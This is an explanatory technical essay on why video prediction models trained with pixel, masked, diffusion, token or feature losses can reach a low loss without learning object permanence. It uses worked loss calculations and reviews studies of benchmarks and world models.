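# Why video prediction models can reach a low loss without learning objects

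## What video prediction training asks of a model

Video prediction is a way to train neural networks on video without human labels. A training program hides part of a clip, usually the later frames and sometimes patches scattered through it, and the network predicts the missing part. The program compares the prediction with the recording and adjusts the network's weights to reduce the difference. *A Review on Deep Learning Techniques for Video Prediction* (Oprea, Martinez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2020) defines the task as predicting frames $\hat{Y}_{t+1},\dots,\hat{Y}_{t+m}$ from context frames $X_{t-n},\dots,X_t$. It classes the task as self-supervised learning because the recording supplies the right answer. Developers use the resulting networks to generate video, to recognise actions, and as "world models", which are learned simulators for robots and other machines that act in physical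 space.

Much of the interest in video prediction rests on the inference that a model that predicts well has learned good representations. Oprea and colleagues state this as an assumption, and Mathieu, Couprie and LeCun (2015) postulated in *Deep multi-scale video prediction beyond mean square error* that features should improve as predictions do. By this reasoning, a network that correctly predicts a ball rolling out from behind a sofa must have kept some information about the ball while the sofa hid it. But the training loss is averaged over the whole picture, and a network can get most of a picture right by continuing its textures and the movement of the camera. Whether the inference holds depends on what the loss measures and what counts as learning an object.

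### Five training losses

A video prediction objective is a training loss that scores a model's guess at missing or future parts of a video. The simplest is next-frame regression. In the version of Mathieu and colleagues, a network $G$ takes past frames $X$, outputs the next frames, and training minimises their distance from the true frames $Y$:

$$\mathcal{L}_p(X,Y)=\lVert G(X)-Y\rVert_p^p$$

With $p=2$ this is squared error summed over pixels, and with $p=1$ it is absolute error.

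Masked pixel reconstruction removes pieces from the middle of a clip as well as the end. Tong, Song and colleagues (2022), in *VideoMAE*, cut each clip into cubes of 16 by 16 pixels and two frames, removed 90 to 95% of them, and trained a network to rebuild the rest of the clip from what remained. With $\Omega$ the set of masked cubes and $I(p)$ the normalised pixels of cube $p$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{p\in\Omega}\lvert I(p)-\hat{I}(p)\rvert^2$$

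Their masks are tube masks, which cover the same image region in every frame.

Video diffusion models work on a compressed code instead of pixels. NVIDIA's Cosmos-Predict1 models, which *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025) describes, include a diffusion branch whose encoder shrinks video by a factor of eight in time, height and width. Training adds Gaussian noise $n$ of strength $\sigma$ to the code $x_0$ of a real video, and a denoiser $D$ tries to recover the clean code:

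$$\mathcal{L}(D,\sigma)=\mathbb{E}\,\lVert D(x_0+n;\sigma)-x_0\rVert_2^2$$

The full loss is a weighted average of this quantity over many noise levels. To continue an existing video, the model receives the context frames alongside the noisy ones, and the loss excludes the context frames. Many recent generators use a formulation called flow matching, which the Cosmos paper treats as theoretically equivalent.

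The other branch of Cosmos-Predict1 works like a language model. A second encoder turns the video into a sequence of integers from a vocabulary of 64,000, and a transformer predicts each integer $v_i$ from the ones before it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NLL}}=-\sum_i \log P(v_i\mid v_1,\dots,v_{i-1})$$

The current generation, *Cosmos 3* (2026), couples autoregressive reasoning with diffusion-based generation in one architecture.

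Latent prediction drops the picture altogether and predicts learned features of the missing video. In V-JEPA, the model that Bardes, Garrido and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Revisiting Feature Prediction for Learning Visual Representations from Video*, an encoder $E$ turns the visible part $x$ into features. A predictor $P$ then estimates the features of the missing part $y$, given only its position $\Delta_y$:

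$$\lVert P(E(x),\Delta_y)-\mathrm{sg}(\bar{E}(y))\rVert_1$$

If the target were simply $E(y)$, the encoder could reach zero error by outputting the same constant for every input. To guard against this, V-JEPA uses a target encoder $\bar{E}$ that is a slow-moving average of $E$, and a stop-gradient operation $\mathrm{sg}$ that keeps training from adjusting the target to suit the prediction. Predicting features is attractive because they can leave out pixel detail that no model could predict. Experiments are needed to determine whether they retain information about objects.

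### What the best possible prediction looks like

Let $Y$ be the value of one pixel, $X$ the context and $a$ the prediction. The expected squared error splits into two terms:

$$\mathbb{E}[(Y-a)^2\mid X]=\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid X)+\big(\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X]-a\big)^2$$

The first term doesn't depend on the prediction $a$, and the second is zero when $a$ equals the conditional mean. So a network that fully minimizes expected squared error outputs, at every pixel, the probability-weighted average of all the futures that fit the context.

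Suppose a white ball on a black background reaches a fork and goes left or right with equal chance. Take one pixel on each path, with black as 0 and white as 1. If a model predicts that the ball goes left, its mean squared error over the two pixels is 0 half the time and 1 the other half, which averages 0.5. If it predicts grey (0.5) at both pixels, the error is always 0.25. The model therefore halves its expected error by predicting two half-transparent balls, even though the real video will show one solid ball. Mathieu and colleagues set out to fix this blur, and they note that it gets worse further into the future.

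With absolute error, the best prediction for each pixel is the median instead of the mean, which helps somewhat. If the ball goes left 60% of the time, the median prediction is a sharp ball on the left. But if the ball is equally likely to take any of three paths, each pixel is black at least two times out of three, so the best prediction is a black frame with no ball. Bardes and colleagues derive the same median result for the features that V-JEPA predicts.

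The expected value of the log loss $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NLL}}$ is instead lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones, so a next-token model can put half its probability on each path, and drawing a sample then produces one sharp ball. Diffusion models can also produce one sharp future, even though their loss is still a squared error and the ideal denoiser still outputs an average, the mean of all clean codes compatible with the noisy one. This is possible because generation removes the noise in many small steps. Each partly cleaned code fits one future a little better than the others, and by the last step it fits only one.

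The sharpness of a prediction is therefore weak evidence of whether a model has learned objects. A network that understood balls perfectly would still predict a blurry one if it were trained with squared error and the ball was equally likely to take either path at a fork. A diffusion model without that understanding can still draw a sharp ball.

### Shortcuts and object concepts

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) give a standard account of how a model can score well for the wrong reasons in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons in images where stars were always at the top right or bottom left and moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new images with the same arrangement, but when they moved the shapes around, it fell to random guessing because it had learned location. Classifying by shape or by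 counting white pixels (the moons were smaller) would have fitted the training images equally well. A shortcut is a rule that does well on the training distribution and on tests drawn from it, but fails when the intended concept is needed.

Held-out clips normally come from the same distribution as the training clips, so a low loss on them doesn't show whether a video model has learned a shortcut or the intended solution. Tong and colleagues warned of one such shortcut. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so a network can often rebuild a missing cube by copying it from one frame away. To prevent this, they used tube masks, which hide the same positions in every frame. On Something-Something V2, a dataset of actions that differ mainly in their motion, the fine-tuned model reached 69.6% accuracy after training with tube masks, 68.3% with random masks at the same 90% ratio, and 61.5% with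 masks over whole frames. Tube masks block copying only for things that hold nearly still, because a moving object leaves the tube and becomes visible elsewhere.

Geirhos and colleagues contrast generative models with classifiers, which can use any single feature that separates the classes. A video predictor cannot ignore shape altogether, because it has to draw the shape. This does not rule out shortcut learning, however. An average loss can be low while the predictions are badly wrong in a few places, and Geirhos and colleagues note that language models such as BERT still learned shortcuts despite partly unsupervised training. They advise against crediting a network with a high-level ability where shortcut learning adequately explains the result, but they do not claim that networks lack such abilities.

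What, then, is the intended concept here? An object concept is a representation of a thing that keeps its identity and place when unseen, takes up space, and affects other things. In practice it should let a model do the following:

- predict that an object behind a cover still exists, and where it will come out (object permanence);
- keep its identity, so that a red cube does not return as a blue ball;
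- rule out futures in which two solid things pass through each other;
- predict what would change if the object were absent.

The first three come from research on infants. *Training Object Permanence in World Models* (2026) traces the idea of object permanence to Jean Piaget, who thought it developed gradually through action, and to later experiments by Renée Baillargeon that found it in infants as young as 3.5 months. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the fourth with a silver ball rolling down a path. The ball must change course if a brick is in the way and continue straight if the path is clear. A model that has learned only that balls keep rolling gets the clear path right, so the test needs both scenes to reveal that the model ignores the brick. Other benchmarks test understanding of causes with questions. According to *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting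 with the World through Video* (2026), Physion's questions are about whether objects will touch, and CLEVRER's require predictions and explanations of collisions.

The definition doesn't specify how a network stores any of this. Some models, such as Loci-Looped (Traub, Becker and colleagues, 2023, *Learning Object Permanence from Videos via Latent Imaginations*), reserve a separate slot for each object, but a network without slots could also satisfy the definition.

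### How researchers test for object concepts

In the next-token formula above, the tokens before $v_i$ come from the real recording. Training or scoring a model this way is called teacher forcing. In a rollout, the model's own outputs become its input, and errors accumulate. Mathieu and colleagues predicted one frame from four real ones, then fed the prediction back in to get a second. In moving parts of the image, the signal-to-noise ratio of their squared-error model fell from 27.6 decibels on the first predicted frame to 22.5 on the second. When the last real frame was repeated as the prediction, the ratio fell only from 28.6 to 26.3, so the longer horizon probably doesn't explain the model's whole drop.

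The difference between teacher forcing and a rollout is large for hidden objects. Under teacher forcing, a model that has kept no information about the ball behind the sofa makes an error when the ball emerges, but the next real frame shows the ball and ordinary extrapolation works again. In a rollout, no real frame arrives to restore the ball. The longer videos in the *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* paper are an extreme case. The diffusion model makes one clip from a single image, then five more, each from the last nine frames of the previous clip. If an object is out of sight in all nine frames, the input for the next clip doesn't show it at all.

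In the violation-of-expectation test, psychologists show infants a possible event and a matched impossible one, and take longer looking as a sign that the impossible event broke an expectation. For video models, researchers use prediction error instead of looking time and call it "surprise". Comparing matched films matters because raw error is a poor guide. Riochet, Ynocente Castro and colleagues (2018) point out in *IntPhys 2019* that a model could place every object correctly and still score badly for getting colours or textures wrong.

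Their benchmark, usually called IntPhys, builds its films in sets of four. In the simplest case a screen rises in front of one or two objects, hides them, and drops again. Two films are possible (one object before and one after, or two and two) and two are impossible (one becomes two, or two become one). The possible pair and the impossible pair contain exactly the same frames, pixel for pixel, and only the order in which beginnings meet endings differs. A preference for busier or emptier pictures gains nothing. The model gives each film a plausibility score $P$, for instance its prediction error with the sign reversed, and the relative error rate over $N$ sets is

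$$L_R=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mathbb{1}\Big[\sum_j P(\mathrm{Pos}_i^j)<\sum_j P(\mathrm{Imp}_i^j)\Big]$$

which is 0.5 for guessing. A stricter absolute measure compares films across sets, where a possible event in a complicated scene may produce more error than an impossible one in a simple scene.

IntPhys has three blocks, which test object permanence, shape constancy and continuity of motion. Each block varies the number of objects, the complexity of their motion and whether the violation happens in the open or behind a screen. The training videos show only possible events. Riochet and colleagues first tried predicting pixels, found the predicted object motion unconvincing, and switched to predicting masks that mark where the objects are. Their convolutional network, trained to predict 35 frames ahead, had a relative error on permanence of 0.07 when the change was visible and 0.52 when it was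 hidden. People, who rated films one at a time, had error rates of 18% when it was visible and 30% when it was hidden.

Newer models do much better on these films. Bordes and colleagues report accuracies of 87.2% for V-JEPA 2 and 85.4% for Cosmos-Predict1-4B, though *Tracking Is Not Permanence* (2026) points out that each is the best of several runs. On the photorealistic scenes of IntPhys 2, the same two models scored 57.5% and 49.4%, while people scored 96.4%. The method is also limited because it computes surprise over windows of typically 16 to 32 frames. If an object disappeared before the window began, the model has no information about it.

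Linear probes instead test what information a model's activations contain. A researcher freezes the network, records its activations $h$ and fits a linear map $Wh+b$ to some fact about the scene, such as the position of the ball behind the sofa. If the map works on new videos, the activations contain that fact in an easily readable form, but the network may not use it to make predictions. Probes also need a baseline, so *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) probes the compressed video code as well as the diffusion models. They also need labelled failures, which the IntPhys training set lacks, so *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (2026) split the 360 labelled development videos it used, leaving 72 for the final test. With 72 videos, the accuracy of random guessing has a standard error of about six percentage points.

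All five losses add up errors over many positions and times, and an ability lowers the total only where the prediction depends on it. An object concept includes abilities ranging from expecting a hidden object to still be there to working out what would change if it were absent. Which of these does a low average loss require?

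## How little of the loss depends on objects

Of these abilities, object permanence is the one whose effect on the loss is easiest to measure. Suppose two models make the same predictions except when an object passes behind a cover. The first tracks the hidden object and predicts when and where it will reappear, while the second predicts as if the object stopped existing once it was out of sight. The difference between their average losses is the entire reduction in loss that the second model could get from learning to track hidden objects as the first does.

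### The price of a forgotten ball

While a ball is behind a sofa, both models draw the sofa and neither makes an error. The forgetful model goes wrong only when the ball comes out, because it draws bare floor where the ball should be. Let $d$ be the difference in brightness between ball and floor, on a scale from 0 to 1, so that each wrong pixel adds $d^2$ to the squared error. The ball covers a share $a$ of the image, the mistake lasts for $m$ of the clip's $T$ frames, and a share $p$ of all clips contain such an event. Averaged over every pixel of every clip, the extra error is

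$$\Delta L = p\times\frac{m}{T}\times a\times d^2$$

Teacher forcing keeps $m$ small. The first real frame after the ball emerges gives the model the ball's position and the second gives its speed, so $m$ is about two whether the ball spent five frames behind the sofa or fifty.

Some illustrative values, which come from no dataset, give a sense of scale. A ball with a radius of 16 pixels covers $a=0.0123$ of a 256 by 256 image. Let 5% of clips contain a reappearance ($p=0.05$), with $m=2$, $T=64$ and a brightness difference of 0.3 ($d^2=0.09$). Then

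$$\Delta L = 0.05\times\frac{2}{64}\times 0.0123\times 0.09\approx 1.7\times10^{-6}$$

When the camera pans, a model may shift the picture by slightly too little. For a small shift error $\delta$, each pixel is wrong by roughly $\delta$ times the local slope of the brightness, so the mean squared error is $\delta^2G$, where $G$ is the average squared slope in the direction of the pan. With an illustrative $G$ of 0.004, a shift error of half a pixel adds 0.001 to the loss in every frame, about 580 times as much as failing to track the hidden ball. An error of a fiftieth of a pixel would add about as much as failing to track every hidden ball in the dataset.

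The ratio depends heavily on the data. If every clip hid a ball, the loss from forgetting it would rise by a factor of 20, and making the ball white and the floor black would raise it by another factor of 11. Forgetting an object that fills a quarter of the picture adds about 20 times as much loss as forgetting the small ball. Training on rollouts would also increase this loss, because the error could then last for 30 frames instead of two. If the camera is still, the pan term disappears. Learning object permanence can therefore reduce the loss far more on a simulated dataset of balls and screens than on ordinary footage.

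Other changes push the ratio the opposite way. If the ball is equally likely to come out at any of $k$ separate places, the best squared-error prediction is $k$ faint balls, and the gain from remembering it falls to $\Delta L/k$. Pixel scaling also matters. VideoMAE normalises each patch, and *Tracking Is Not Permanence* points out that any flat-coloured object then matches a patch with no variation, so its contrast stops counting. With a textured ball, the large VideoMAE model showed signs of a hidden 32-pixel ball for about 0.3 seconds, weak signs of a 16-pixel ball, and none of smaller ones.

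Log loss replaces $d^2$ with a difference in log probability, which can be much larger. Suppose the model that tracks the ball gives the correct token a probability of 0.9 and the forgetful model gives it 0.001. The forgetful model's loss on that token is higher by $\ln 900\approx 6.8$ nats (the unit of log loss with natural logarithms). But this difference is still multiplied by $p$, $m/T$ and $a$, which with the values above reduce it to 0.00013 nats per token. Slightly better texture prediction that lowered the loss by 0.01 nats on every token would reduce the loss by over 75 times as much.

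### How a small term becomes a late lesson

The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so a term that adds little to the loss usually adds little to each weight update. In a toy case, let $v$ be the fraction of the ball's contrast that the model restores when the ball reappears, so the remaining loss is $w(1-v)^2$ with $w=1.7\times10^{-6}$. Each step of gradient descent with step size $\eta$ multiplies the shortfall $1-v$ by $1-2\eta w$. The pan error shrinks by the same rule with $w=0.001$, so the model needs about 580 times as many steps to halve the ball's error as to halve the pan's.

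Real networks share their weights between tasks, which makes the timing harder to predict. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) restates a classical result for two-layer linear networks trained with squared error. Starting from small weights, gradient descent learns the principal components of the task one at a time, the strongest first, and a component of strength $s$ takes time proportional to $1/s$. But the order depends on the optimiser. Under spectral gradient descent, which the paper analyses to understand the Muon optimiser, the weak components finish first. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) likewise found that networks mostly learned simpler mappings faster, under both squared error and cross-entropy, but that the order reversed for a ResNet (a common image network) trained with Adam. So a small gradient makes late learning likely but not certain.

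Researchers call the general tendency simplicity bias. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes an experiment by Shah and colleagues in which each example joined a handwritten digit to a photograph. One class paired a 0 with a car and the other paired a 1 with a truck, so either half was enough to identify the class. The trained networks used only the digit, and swapping the photograph did not change their answers. Larger networks, regularisation and ensembles didn't help. But the thesis also reports that networks do attend to the photographs when their most important features are isolated using the top ranks of the weights, so the unused information may still be present.

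The position paper *Position* (2026) reviews work showing that networks tend to learn averages first, then correlations between pairs of inputs, and more complicated statistics later. The paper cautions that the real bias may simply be towards patterns that occur often. Under either explanation, networks should be late to learn to predict when a hidden object will reappear, because reappearances are rare and predicting them means linking frames that lie far apart.

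A related effect is gradient starvation. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) coined the term for a case in which one feature appears in every example of a class and a second appears in only some of them. As the network learns the common feature, it classifies those examples correctly, their gradients shrink, and little signal remains from which to learn the rare one. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) turned this into a definition. If $z_j^*$ is the trained network's response to feature $j$ and $s_i$ is the strength of feature $i$, then $i$ starves $j$ when

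$$\frac{dz_j^*}{d(s_i^2)}<0$$

Strengthening one feature weakens the response to the other. The paper proves this for two coupled features of unequal strength, in a simplified network that sorts examples into two classes with a cross-entropy loss. In the paper's small demonstration with points in a plane, a network used both axes when the two classes overlapped slightly along the horizontal axis. After a small shift separated the classes by a margin of 0.1, the network ignored the vertical axis, and neither longer training nor a different optimiser made the network use it.

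The proof does not cover video prediction with squared error, and the analogy is only partial. However well a model predicts the background, the missing ball leaves an error of $d^2$ per pixel, which keeps producing a gradient. But a ball is visible for most of a clip, and in those frames a model can extrapolate its position from the last two real images without any lasting memory. Lasting memory therefore reduces the error only in the $m$ frames after a ball reappears.

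### Copying the last frame

The simplest predictor repeats the last real frame. If the camera is still, it gets everything that doesn't move exactly right. Suppose the ball from the example rolls four pixels per frame. Repeating the frame leaves two crescents of error, one where the ball has arrived and one where it has left, which together cover 0.4% of the image. This prediction contains no motion, yet its mean squared error is about 0.00035, a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 34.5 decibels. Even in the moving regions that Mathieu and colleagues scored, repeating the last frame scored better than their network trained with squared error.

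Rane, Szügyi and colleagues (2019), in *PredNet and Predictive Coding*, showed that a trained network can fall back on copying the previous frame. PredNet predicts the next frame and passes its errors up through a stack of layers. They trained ten versions, each with five to seven million parameters, on the Something-Something video dataset. To avoid rewarding still predictions, they scored only frames with movement and reported the improvement over copying. They also devised a measure that multiplies a prediction's similarity to the true next frame by its difference from the previous one, so a pure copy scores zero.

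When the previous two frames showed no sign of motion, PredNet repeated the last one. When the motion was smooth and steady, it continued the object's movement. When the direction was uncertain, as with a thumb that might move up, move down or stay still, it blurred the region. PredNet also copied the last frame at high frame rates, because almost nothing changed between frames, and at low ones, because the jumps were too abrupt to predict.

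PredNet also went back to copying after two steps of a rollout. Rane and colleagues explain that it uses the difference between its input frames as a cue for motion, and once its own predictions become the input, the motion seems to have stopped. They concluded that PredNet learns useful features only from videos with continuous motion, such as the driving footage its inventors had tested it on. The result shows that next-frame training can lead to this outcome, but PredNet is small and old by current standards, so it is little evidence of how often this happens in large models.

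### Small objects that went missing

Developers of world models for games and robots noticed the problem early. Okada and Taniguchi (2020) named it "object vanishing" in *Dreaming*. They studied Dreamer, an agent that learns a world model partly by reconstructing camera images and then practises inside that model. On five simulated robot tasks, its reconstructions lost small or thin objects that the task depended on. They attributed this to the factor $a$, because errors on small objects are insignificant next to errors on the large objects and uninformative textures that fill most of the image. When they removed the image decoder and trained the model to pick out the matching frame from a set of others, the agent scored best on all five tasks. This fits their explanation, but the improvement may have had other causes, since they also changed the dynamics model and added random cropping,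 and a plainer version of the matching loss had made Dreamer worse in earlier work.

*Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020) presents DreamerV2, which did at least as well as four rival methods on every Atari game except Video Pinball. The paper's hypothesis is that the reconstruction loss neglects the ball, which is a single pixel. *Neural Algorithmic Reasoners are Implicit Planners* (2021) describes an Atari model trained on pixel reconstruction whose output images "completely ignored the foreground". *Unsupervised Object-Based Transition Models for 3D Partially Observable Environments* (2021) computes the loss between predicted and actual objects because the background accounts for most of the pixels in most scenes.

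When a model works on a compressed code, an object can disappear before prediction begins. Bordes and colleagues inspected how Cosmos reconstructed the context frames of one test video and found that a small ball faded after a few frames, although it was still visible in the original. If the code omits the ball, no loss computed on the code can reward a model for predicting it. Bordes and colleagues speculate that the ball faded because it was small, but they had also sharply reduced the video's frame rate to fit the model.

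Newer systems show related failures. In a robot model that *Frozen Flows Forget* (2026) examines, a grasped object was missing from steps 28 to 40 of a 64-step rollout, then reappeared in the basket where the robot was meant to put it. *Multiplayer Interactive World Models with Representation Autoencoders* (2026) gives an example that depends on $p$, the share of clips, rather than on size. In its game, cars knock a ball around an arena. The model handles the ball correctly in play, but an untouched ball starts to drift. The paper attributes this to how rarely the ball lies still in the data.

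### Giving the ball its own loss

All of these explanations were proposed after the failure. In *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested one by changing the loss. They retrained five published game-playing agents on Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, and froze each agent's world model. An independent player then controlled the paddle inside each frozen model. Balls vanished, reversed direction in mid-air or bounced wrongly off the paddle. New players trained entirely inside the frozen models did badly in the real game. With DIAMOND, a diffusion model that predicts pixels, the original agent scored 19.7 and the new player scored −9.6. With STORM, a transformer, the scores were 18.7 and −21.0. These figures come from one training run per agent and 20 games per player.

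Their remedy adds a second reconstruction loss on the ball alone. With $m_p=1$ for values inside the ball and 0 elsewhere, it is

$$L_{\text{ball}}=\frac{\sum_p m_p(x_p-\hat{x}_p)^2}{\max\big(1,\sum_p m_p\big)}$$

Dividing by the number of ball pixels removes the factor $a$, so a tiny ball counts as much as a large one. The segmentation program SAM2 supplied the ball's outline during training. Lu and colleagues trained each model with and without this loss on the same 100,000 steps of recorded play, using three random seeds. They then trained identical new players on the images the models generated.

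| World model | Score without ball loss | Score with ball loss | Weight of ball loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −19.2 ± 3.2 | −13.4 ± 1.7 | 0.1 |
| DIAMOND | −9.6 ± 4.5 | −1.0 ± 4.2 | 0.01 |
| TWISTER | −20.3 ± 0.9 | −8.3 ± 10.5 | 1.0 |
| Simulus | −16.8 ± 3.8 | −5.1 ± 5.7 | 0.01 |
| STORM | −21.0 ± 0.0 | −21.0 ± 0.0 | 0.01 |

Four of the five improved, as the loss-share account predicts. The sizes of the gains are less certain than the table suggests, because Lu and colleagues chose each weight from three candidates using the same test that produced the final scores. The wrong weight could cancel the benefit or do harm. DIAMOND fell to −18.7 with a weight of 0.1, and DreamerV3 scored −21.0 with either 0.01 or 1.0. Every player also remained far from a score of 21. STORM's main fault was that its paddle did not respond properly to commands, which drawing the ball better does not fix.

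Lu and colleagues offer another reason why strong agents contain weak world models. During normal training, the agent keeps collecting real games and the model keeps updating on them, so the model only has to be right about situations close to current play. They call the model a "local data augmentor", meaning that it supplies extra practice but never has to work as a simulator by itself. To test this, they stopped updating the models partway through training while the agents kept learning. DreamerV3's final score fell from 1.0 to −19.0 or lower, and DIAMOND's fell from 20.8 to between 11.4 and 16.2. Simulus did slightly better when frozen, and STORM showed no consistent pattern. They describe the results as partial support. The explanation is compatible with the loss-share account, since a model that constantly receives new real frames rarely has to track the ball for long.

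Liu and Tang (2026), in *Events, Not Pixels*, had such models predict 60 steps of Atari play, replaced selected steps with real ones, and measured how much the error in the predicted score fell. Replacing the few steps around a reward or the end of a game removed a median of 70% of that error, compared with 17% for the same number of random steps and 15% for the steps with the largest squared pixel error. The frames around rewards and game endings had a median pixel error 0.85 times that of the others, so they do not stand out in the pixel loss.

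The same study also contains evidence that the loss alone is not to blame. On the game Freeway, a network trained with squared error produced only 9% of the reward events at the right step, while a diffusion model produced 94%. When Liu and Tang trained the diffusion model's network with a deterministic squared error, it still produced 95%, so the architecture made the difference. Networks can easily miss events that contribute little to the loss, but some learn them anyway.

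### Shuffling the frames

Pong models are much smaller than commercial video generators. In *VideoJAM*, Chefer, Singer and colleagues (2025) studied a text-to-video diffusion model with four billion parameters. They suspected that its loss depends mostly on colour and texture and little on the order of events. To test this, they took 35,000 training videos, added the level of noise found at a random step out of 100 in the generation process, and measured the loss. They then shuffled each video's frames and measured the loss again.

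Up to about step 60, the loss was nearly the same whether or not the frames were shuffled. A model that cleaned up each frame separately would show the same pattern, so at these noise levels the model seems to have made little use of frame order. These steps matter because, in a second experiment, they determined a video's coarse motion. Chefer and colleagues plot the losses but do not state the size of the remaining gap. Heavy noise hides fine movement from any model, which probably explains some of the insensitivity to order. Shuffling strongly affected the modified model's loss, but that model also received and predicted a motion signal, so the comparison does not separate the effect of the loss from that of the extra input.

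The modification trains the model to predict optical flow together with the picture. Two enlarged linear layers take in and output the flow, and the picture and flow share everything between them. Fine-tuning used three million videos, less than 3% of the original training set. During generation, a technique called Inner-Guidance also uses the model's own flow prediction to guide the video. On 128 prompts, raters preferred the modified model's motion to the original's in 82.0% of comparisons for the smaller model and 72.7% for a larger one with 30 billion parameters. An automatic motion score rose from 78.3 to 93.7 for the smaller model and from 88.1 to 92.4 for the larger one, while the appearance scores barely changed.

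It is less clear how much of this came from the new training target. When Chefer and colleagues dropped the flow signal during generation, the smaller model's automatic score was still 90.1, which suggests that most of the improvement came from training. But raters preferred the full method to this version in 80.2% of comparisons, almost as often as they preferred it to the original model, which suggests that the steering was responsible. The base models also weren't given extra fine-tuning for comparison.

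The method's remaining weaknesses fit the formula. It works less well when the moving object covers a small part of the frame, and it handles contact poorly. In one generated clip, a ball changes course before the player's foot reaches it. Chefer and colleagues attribute the problem with small objects to low resolution and the way they encode flow as colour. But a flow loss also averages over the whole image, so a small object has a small share of it too.

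### Would a perfect predictor need objects?

Rane and colleagues cite a hypothesis from earlier research that accurate prediction requires a model to learn the structure of objects and the ways in which they can change. In its strict form the argument is sound. Let $f^*$ be the best possible prediction under squared error and $f$ the model's. The decomposition in the previous section implies that the model's excess loss over the minimum is

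$$\varepsilon=\mathbb{E}\big[(f-f^*)^2\big]$$

If $\varepsilon=0$, the model must match $f^*$ in every situation that the data contain, including the ball's return from behind the sofa.

The argument weakens quickly once $\varepsilon$ is above zero, because a model can then have any fault that adds less than $\varepsilon$ to the loss. In the worked example, a model that predicts the pan perfectly but forgets every ball has an excess loss of 0.0000017, while one that remembers every ball but predicts the pan half a pixel short has an excess of 0.001. The first model therefore ranks far better by loss. To infer object permanence from the loss, someone would have to know that $\varepsilon$ was below $p(m/T)a\,d^2$, but nobody knows the minimum loss for natural video, because it depends on how much of the future is truly unpredictable. Even $\varepsilon=0$ would not constrain the model's predictions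 for scenes that never occur in the data.

Defenders of the argument can reply that training does not stop at the first easy gains. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino et al., 2026) treats learning as compression, which minimizes the length of the model's description plus the length of the data once the model has encoded them. A complex feature replaces a shortcut when it shortens the encoded data by more than it lengthens the model's description. The saving on the data grows with every example, while the added description length stays fixed, so the switch happens once there is enough data. On a partly synthetic classification benchmark, neural networks switched between features in the order that this theory predicts. In the illustrative log loss above, remembering the ball saves about 1.3 nats in a clip of 10,000 tokens, or 1.3 million nats over a million clips.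 That saving could well outweigh the longer description of a model that remembers the ball, provided that training finds such a model.

Some parts of an object concept also reduce the loss more than others. In clips that contain the example ball, predicting its motion correctly while it is visible reduces squared error about ten times as much as remembering it while it is hidden. Training therefore favors learning that the ball's pixels travel together much more strongly than learning that the ball continues to exist behind the sofa. If one representation served both purposes, a model that learned tracking could learn permanence with little extra training, and permanence's tiny share of the loss would matter much less.

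## How texture statistics lower the loss

A model can predict most of a video frame without knowing which objects are in it, because each small piece of the frame resembles the pieces around it. Suppose training hides a patch of carpet 16 pixels wide. The surrounding carpet shows the patch's colour, shading and stripe direction, and the previous frame probably shows the patch itself. Filling the gap from this nearby information alone is called local inpainting, and it works just as well for fur, grass and sky.

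### Filling a gap from its surroundings

Brightness in natural images mostly changes slowly from place to place. A power spectrum measures this by splitting an image into waves and recording how much of the variance in brightness each wave carries. Broad waves, which cross the image only a few times, have a low spatial frequency. A picture of tree trunks with little leaf detail, as *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) explains, has its power concentrated at low frequencies. *On scale-invariant properties in natural images and their simulations* (2022) computed the spectrum for random patches of photographs and found that power falls roughly with the square of the frequency $k$:

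$$S(k)\approx\frac{A}{k^2}$$

An image also contains more fine waves than broad ones, in proportion to $k$. The variance between two frequencies is therefore

$$\int_{k_1}^{k_2}\frac{A}{k^2}\,2\pi k\,dk=2\pi A\ln\frac{k_2}{k_1}$$

so every doubling of frequency carries the same amount. An image 256 pixels wide has seven doublings, from 1 cycle per image to 128. The lowest four cover the waves that are at least 16 pixels long. They carry about 57% of the variance but make up only 1.6% of the waves. A model that reproduced those waves and nothing else would remove more than half of the squared error of a flat grey guess.

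A model can fill in missing pixels because neighbouring pixels are correlated. If two pixels have variance $\sigma^2$ and correlation $\rho$, the best linear prediction of one from the other has a mean squared error of $\sigma^2(1-\rho^2)$. For example, this error is less than 10% of the variance when $\rho$ is 0.95, and 75% when $\rho$ is 0.5. Under an inverse-square spectrum, correlation falls by about the same amount each time the distance doubles, so the nearest pixels help most.

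A model can fill in a missing patch by matching the average brightness of the surroundings, then continuing the shading and any edges that run into the gap. If another frame shows the same place, the model can also copy the fine pattern. Without such a frame, it cannot predict where each hair or blade of grass lies, so the prediction with the lowest squared error is a smooth average. The model will also miss edges that begin inside the gap and anything that neither the surroundings nor nearby frames show, such as a ball about to roll out from behind a sofa. Predicting the ball is the only one of these cases that requires memory of a hidden object.

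Local information also seems to be enough for much of what diffusion models do. *Local Diffusion Models and Phases of Data Distributions* (2025) notes the practical success of models that remove noise from each part of an image using only the area around it.

### How masks leak the answer

Masked video reconstruction gives a model both kinds of neighbour, in space and in time. In a typical setup, a 16-frame clip becomes 8 time steps with 14 by 14 patches each. A random mask hides 90% of these pieces. For any hidden piece, each of the other seven time steps shows the same position with a probability of 0.1, so the chance that at least one does is

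$$1-0.9^7\approx0.52$$

If nothing moves, over half of the masked patches have a visible copy in another frame. The share is 87% with 75% masking and 30% with 95% masking. Masking whole frames leaves a visible copy of everything that stays still. Tube masking leaves none because it hides the same positions in every frame.

This redundancy explains why video models need heavier masking than image models, which usually hide 75% of the patches. In *Masked Autoencoders As Spatiotemporal Learners*, Feichtenhofer, Fan and colleagues (2022) give the extreme case of a video with $T$ identical frames, where a random $1/T$ of the patches would reveal most of the picture. They found that masking 90% worked best, and that 50% and 75% did worse even though the encoder received more of each video.

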